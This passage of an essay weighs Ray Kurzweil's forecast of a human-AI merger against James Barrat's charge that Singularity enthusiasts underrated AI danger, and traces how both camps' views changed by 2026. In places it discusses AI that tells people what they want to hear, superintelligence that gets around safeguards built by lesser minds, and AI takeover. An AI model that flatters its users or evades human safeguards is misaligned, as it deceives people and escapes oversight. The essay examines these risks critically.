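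Engineers compare brain-computer links by how many bits they carry each second. Able-bodied people using a mouse manage 8 to 10 bits per second, and one Neuralink participant passed 10 within his first week, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports more than 200 for the company's own Connexus implant, on a benchmark the company introduced.

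A faster connection may not help much. Paradromics also describes work by Zheng and Meister, who estimate that any human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second, however much the senses take in. If they are right, the best implants already carry about as much as a person can deliberately send. Kurzweil's link would have to work differently, by joining simulated neurons to living ones below the level of deliberate choice. His best precedent is a kind of implant that can partly replace the hippocampus, which forms and stores memories. The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg* mentions this implant, but adds that nobody has yet invented the noninvasive method Kurzweil hopes to use to install such devices.

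Healthy people would also want to know that an implant would stay safe for decades. Tu (2026) reviewed the evidence in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* and found that the studies were small, some shared patients, and long-term follow-up was incomplete. He advises against treating any existing design as generally safe.

Kurzweil usually answers objections about small numbers by saying that they double. He told Thompson that when researchers had finished only 1 percent of the human genome after seven years, he thought they were almost done, because 1 percent is seven doublings from 100. But by the same arithmetic, going from 200 people with implants to a billion would take about 22 doublings, or one roughly every seven months to get there before 2040. Neuralink went from 21 participants in January 2026 to just over 30 in November, well short of one doubling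 in ten months. Regulators limit the size of trials, so growth could speed up sharply after approval, and the argument might hold with fewer than a billion people. Still, a link for healthy people in the 2030s looks very optimistic, while the AI half of Kurzweil's forecast is roughly on time.

### Who would be in charge?

Even if the link works and arrives in time, the brain would have to steer a mind of which it was a tiny part. If the artificial part had thousands of times the brain's capacity, the brain would supply less than a tenth of 1 percent of the total capacity. By 2045, on Kurzweil's forecast, it would supply less than a millionth.

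The human part of a merged mind would also be slow. Kurzweil puts neural processing at several hundred cycles per second and digital technology at several billion, so a computer completes about ten million cycles in the time a neuron takes to complete one. A merged mind that waited for its human part to approve each decision would lose to one that didn't wait. The competition that Good feared between nations would push people to leave their own brains out of more and more decisions.

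Kurzweil could reasonably answer that the larger part of a mind need not be the part in control. Hunger and fear depend heavily on small, ancient regions of the brain, yet they still direct what people do with their much larger neocortex. But those regions evolved with the neocortex in a single body, and neither survives without the other. The artificial neurons would run on computers probably owned by a company, which could change the software. Kurzweil warned in 2005 that once people have software running in their brains, the stakes in defending against malicious code will be "immeasurably greater".

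Merging could also let the AI shape the person's thoughts more than the person could shape the AI's, if putting information into the brain remains easier than getting it out. Max Hodak of Science Corp., which works on joining computers to brains, told Time that getting information in is easy at present and getting it out is the hard part.

The person might not notice if the artificial part came to dominate. Barrat calls neural networks "black box" systems whose inner workings nobody understands, and concludes that they can never be verifiably safe. Kurzweil agrees that such systems can give a correct answer without being able to explain it. People can't inspect their own neurons either, but they have thousands of years of experience with how human minds go wrong, and none with how these systems do. If the artificial part dominated, its goals would matter far more than the person's, and its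 designers would still have to make a superintelligence safe, which is the problem Kurzweil hoped the merger would solve.

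## Did the Singularity movement underrate the danger?

Barrat also accuses Singularity enthusiasts of saying too little about what could go wrong. When Smithsonian magazine asked who was most likely to try to refute his book, he named Kurzweil, whom he called the "chief apologist" for advanced technology. He said Kurzweil's books portray the future as a "rapturous" singularity, and that Kurzweil "anticipated only good things" from machines smarter than people. In his own book, Barrat spreads the blame more widely, writing that experts who never questioned AI's safety were "suffering from delusions" and that the failure to explore the threat is "almost society-wide".

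Kurzweil did not expect only good outcomes. It is harder to tell whether he mentioned the bad ones too briefly, as the AI lecturers did when they left disaster for the last few minutes of their talks.

### Kurzweil's early warnings

Kurzweil helped prompt the best-known warning of the period, which came from Bill Joy, a computer scientist he later defended. The two met by chance in a hotel bar at a conference in the autumn of 1998, and Kurzweil gave Joy part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The manuscript quoted a passage arguing that people might come to depend on machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. Readers learned only on turning the page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written it.

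In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay Wired published in April 2000, Bill Joy dated his unease to the day he met Kurzweil. He wrote that he felt sure Kurzweil was understating the probability of a bad outcome. Barrat made the same complaint thirteen years later.

Kurzweil returned to the subject in *The Singularity Is Near*, which has a chapter on the "deeply intertwined promise and peril" of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. There he argued, much as Barrat does, that a greater intelligence would always find a way around safeguards designed by a lesser one.

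Kurzweil does tend to leave the dangers until late, though. They fill the eighth of nine chapters in his 2005 book and the seventh of eight in his 2024 book, where only a short "Dialogue with Cassandra", named after the prophet of Greek myth whom nobody believed, follows. Publishers Weekly complained in its review of the 2024 book that Kurzweil treats the possible harms of technology "largely in passing". His publisher, Penguin Random House, uses his optimism to promote the book, citing The Boston Globe's line that no one is more optimistic about technology than Kurzweil.

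### "Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence"

In December 2014, a year after Barrat's book came out, Kurzweil published *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence* in TIME. He was responding to the physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who had both warned that AI could threaten human civilization. Kurzweil accepted that AI might become an existential threat but said it wouldn't be the first, recalling the civil defence drills he spent under a school desk as a child.

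Kurzweil argued that films misrepresent the danger by showing a few people fighting over "the AI", or the AI fighting everyone, when one or two billion people already have AI in their hands. He cited the psychologist Steven Pinker's finding that the rate of death in war had fallen hundreds-fold in six centuries. He also said that the guidelines from the biologists' meeting at Asilomar had kept biotechnology free of significant problems for 39 years. He forecast that human-level AI was at least fifteen years away, so he thought people had time to devise standards for it too.

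Most of Kurzweil's argument is about people misusing AI. The Pinker data he cites, for example, measure how often humans kill one another. Kurzweil also suggested encrypted safeguards against "unauthorized uses", but these would not stop a machine whose authorized owner had given it a badly chosen goal. Putting AI in a billion hands also helps little if everyone uses copies of the same system and that system has a dangerous aim, because every copy would have that aim. Kurzweil's essay mentions the possibility that worries Barrat most, an AI whose own goals endanger people, only as the plot of a film.

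Kurzweil was even less direct in 2017. In a Fortune interview reproduced in the Kurzweil Library's *Why futurist Ray Kurzweil isn't worried about technology stealing your job* (2017), he was asked whether AI posed an existential threat. He replied that people are quick to notice bad news because doing so once helped them survive, and that technology has helped us more than it has hurt us. He may well be right about technology on average, but a good average up to that point would be no comfort if AI killed everyone. Of all his replies, this one fits Barrat's charge best. Yet in the same year he told Thompson that he had long talked about both promise and peril, which was true.

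### What had changed by 2024

Kurzweil (2024) sounds much more worried in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, a second TIME essay, published in June 2024 and adapted from his new book. He writes that people won't be able to fully understand most of a superintelligent AI's decisions, even if it explains them, just as the best Go player could not fully follow the reasoning of a program far above human level. He also sees a growing risk that AI systems will say what they think people want to hear, so he recommends research on "eliciting latent knowledge", which looks for ways to make an AI report everything relevant that it knows.

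He also expects military powers to race for superintelligence, because it could decide wars and bring enormous wealth. He says this race makes them more likely to neglect alignment, the work of making an AI's aims fit human wellbeing. Barrat and Good had said much the same about competition.

But his conclusion has barely changed. He still calls better government and social institutions the most important way to keep AI safe, in almost the same words as in 2014. He still says that AI will reflect human values because it will "be us", as he did in 2005. He also repeats another argument from 2005, that each step towards superintelligence must win acceptance in the market, which gives developers strong reasons to build something beneficial.

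The market argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Customers can reject a harmful product only if they can see the harm, and Kurzweil has just said that they won't understand most of what a superintelligence decides. An army trying to beat a rival army also doesn't depend on customers.

He ends "cautiously optimistic" because humanity has so far avoided nuclear war, which most people around him in his youth thought almost inevitable. This is some evidence that people can show restraint with a terrible weapon. But it is only one case, and if there had been a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to draw a lesson from it. A bomb also does nothing until somebody uses it. Barrat told WXXI in May 2026 that people can mostly clean up after an atomic bomb within a few generations, whereas AI "goes and goes".

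Neither TIME essay gives a probability of disaster, so a reader can't tell whether Kurzweil thinks the chance is one in a thousand or one in five. With only his cheerful tone to go on, it is hard to say whether he underrates the danger.

### Why would enthusiasts play it down?

Barrat gave Smithsonian magazine several reasons why people had done so little about the danger. Some experts thought human-level AI was too far away to worry about. Many AI makers had contracts with DARPA, the US military's research agency, and didn't want to raise issues they considered political. He also blamed normalcy bias, which leads people to carry on as usual while a disaster approaches.

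These reasons may explain why ordinary computer scientists were silent in 2013, but they don't apply to Kurzweil. He thought human-level AI was sixteen years away, and he looked forward to having robots in his bloodstream, so he wasn't assuming that life would go on as usual.

Hope seems a more likely explanation. People who believe a technology will save them from dying have a strong reason to want it soon, and to discount warnings that it might kill them first. Barrat's word "rapturous" fits this explanation. In some Christian teaching, the Rapture is when believers rise to meet Christ, and critics have long mocked the Singularity as a rapture for nerds.

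Some Singularity enthusiasts invited comparison with religion. Kurzweil's 2005 book refers to the need for a new religion. A Facebook group called Singularity 2045 asked its followers to send messages about the coming "technological utopia" to friends or strangers at 20:45 on the first day of every month. Others resented the comparison. *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?*, an article on Danaylov's website, insists that belief in the Singularity rests wholly on logic and that the religious language is a smear.

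The comparison to religion might explain why somebody wants to believe in the Singularity, but that wish doesn't make the belief false. The comparison also applies to Barrat's own story, which ends with a far superior power wiping out humanity. In 2026 he made a different complaint about religion, telling WXXI that people had been slow to act on safety partly because they expected God to save them.

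Maisonneuve (2010) reported that Singularitarians tended to feel ecstasy and terror at the same time. The magazine also wrote that if humanity did not survive, they could take comfort in the idea that intelligence would still spread through the universe and turn its "dumb matter" into something of value. Someone comforted by that idea is aware of the danger of extinction but minds it less than Barrat does, and more warnings would not settle that disagreement.

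### The critics inside the movement

Barrat got much of his case from people who called themselves Singularitarians. One of them, Yudkowsky, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of superintelligence. He soon came to believe that such a machine would be dangerous unless its makers first worked out how to shape its goals, and by the middle of the decade the institute had turned to that problem. Barrat went through the same change of mind several years later.

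The two camps worked together for some time. In 2006 Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference. Two years later Kurzweil co-founded Singularity University, which, according to Fortune, focuses on "world-changing technologies". At the end of 2012 the Singularity Institute, which was worried about the Singularity, sold its name and the conference to the more optimistic university. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) the following year, when Barrat's book appeared.

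Even then, the optimists took notice of Barrat. Kurzweil's own website ran a favourable review of *Our Final Invention* by Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI. Barrat's publisher advertises the book with praise from Muehlhauser and from Michael Vassar, a former president of MIRI. It also quotes a line from Singularity Hub, Singularity University's news site, saying that readers could skip coffee that week because the book would keep them awake. Danaylov had Barrat on his podcast for 70 minutes and discussed "the positive bias in the singularity community" with him.

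This makes it hard to accuse the whole movement of underrating the danger. Some members played it down, but others had been warning about it for a decade before Barrat's book appeared. The accusation fits Kurzweil's wing better, which was the one most of the public had heard of. The division has outlasted the old institutions. In *How A.I. Could Reincarnate Your Dead Grandparents*, the journalist David Kushner presents Yudkowsky and Kurzweil as having come to personify the peril and the promise of AI.

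### What reviewers made of the charge

Baum's Scientific American review of Barrat's book came closest to a fair verdict on Kurzweil. Baum noted that Kurzweil acknowledges the risks, but called his overall tone "dangerously optimistic" because it gives the false impression that all is well. He welcomed the book as a counterweight.

Baum disclosed that he knew Barrat personally, had received a free advance copy of the book, was cited in it, and was an unpaid adviser to MIRI. Despite these connections, he did not fully share Barrat's conviction that trouble lay ahead, and said he was "not so sure". Most AI researchers dismissed the idea of an AI takeover, he wrote, and a study he had carried out in 2009 found that even researchers working on AGI were divided. He thought that even a small chance justified serious attention, and he put the chance well above that of a major asteroid strike.

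He also counted only about half a chapter, out of sixteen, on what anyone could do about the danger. By that count, Barrat gave roughly 3 percent of his book to solutions, while the lecturers Barrat complains about gave about 10 percent of their time to the risk.

The psychologist Gary Marcus was similarly measured in The New Yorker, endorsing much less alarm than Barrat called for. In a passage that the Oxford Martin School reproduced, he wrote that most people regard fear of AI as "silly science-fiction drivel", but that Barrat makes a strong case for being "at least a little worried".

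The sharpest criticism came from Peter, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog and mentions no ties to Barrat or MIRI. In a February 2014 review, he calls the book a slightly better organized but less rigorous version of Yudkowsky's ideas. He mainly objects that Barrat is "insufficiently curious" about why so many experts disagree with him and treats them as unable or unwilling to think clearly. In Peter's experience, critics who ignore one step of Yudkowsky's argument have often considered and rejected another step, and concluded that the rest doesn't matter.

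This is a serious problem for the charge that the Singularity movement played down the danger. An expert's calm is not evidence about AI if it comes from normalcy bias, but it is some evidence if the expert has examined the argument and found a weak step. Barrat then needs to answer the expert's objection, which a phrase like "suffering from delusions" doesn't do.

Peter thinks the weakest step is the claim that an AGI might become superintelligent within hours. He writes that many people who have worked on AGI think this too improbable to deserve much attention, and that Barrat gives them no reason to reconsider. The speed matters a great deal to the quarrel with Kurzweil. If the change takes years, people can notice mistakes and correct them, and Kurzweil's faith in institutions and markets looks more reasonable, but if it takes an afternoon, institutions are useless. Peter wanted Barrat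 to spend time on the slower case, and to say whether somebody who puts the chance of an AI conquest at 1 percent should worry, as Baum would clearly say they should.

The review also criticizes Barrat for reasoning too quickly. Barrat insisted that Google must have a secret AGI project because it would obviously want one, even though its research director, Peter Norvig, denied it. The blog replies that wanting AGI doesn't show that a company thinks it can build it. Google bought the AI company DeepMind in January 2014, so Barrat was right about where it was heading, though his argument was poor.

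### From futurists to chief executives

In 2013 Barrat told Smithsonian magazine that the people building AI were "aware of the safety issues" and wanted to help design safeguards. He predicted that many more would get involved once the dangers entered mainstream discussion. He expected companies and the military to keep their work secret, and he wanted public awareness to push policy towards openness. Kurzweil was a natural target for his criticism because such a cheerful spokesman gave the public less reason to worry.

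The dangers did enter mainstream discussion. Evan Dawson, who interviewed Barrat for WXXI in May 2026, pointed out that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic now spend much of their interviews on the risks, rather than just the last five minutes. He also played a clip of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that nobody has yet discovered how to align a very powerful system. According to Dawson, Altman puts the risk of extinction at 2 percent and Amodei puts it at about 25 percent.

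The companies kept building AI anyway. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website for a book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, notes that many heads of AI companies openly acknowledge the threat and talk about reconciling themselves to it. This is awkward for Barrat's original diagnosis, because he expected that talking about the danger would lead people to act on it, and some of the people now talking about it are racing to build AI.

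His accusations have changed accordingly, from excessive hope in Kurzweil's case to greed and corruption. He told WXXI that Altman has his "foot on the gas pedal", and that some of those who should be slowing down think making money is more important than saving the species. He attacked Mark Zuckerberg over Instagram's effects on young women's mental health, and said that rich men had "bought the regulators", though he gave no evidence for this.

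Barrat's proposed remedies have also become more drastic. In 2013 he wanted an Asilomar conference for AI. Researchers held one in 2017, which Kurzweil attended, and drew up a list of principles, including that an arms race in autonomous weapons should be avoided. By 2026 Barrat was saying that if he were king he would unplug AI until people understood it. He wanted inspectors with powers like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a research effort on the scale of Los Alamos, where the United States built the first atomic bombs. He had also lost patience with his old allies at MIRI, saying that after twenty years of work on the problem "they haven't gotten anywhere".

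The sides have become harder to tell apart in other ways. Macmillan Speakers' *James Barrat* advertises that Musk named *Our Final Invention* among five books everyone should read about the future. Musk has since founded his own AI company. The same page says that fear of AI and "uncritical enthusiasm" for it have both surged, and promotes Barrat's 2025 book to readers caught between them.

Barrat no longer targets Kurzweil. When Dawson asked why so few people take the danger seriously, Barrat answered that most people weren't reading the right books. He listed his own, Yudkowsky's, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and Kurzweil's, though he cautioned that Kurzweil is "a big proponent of AI".
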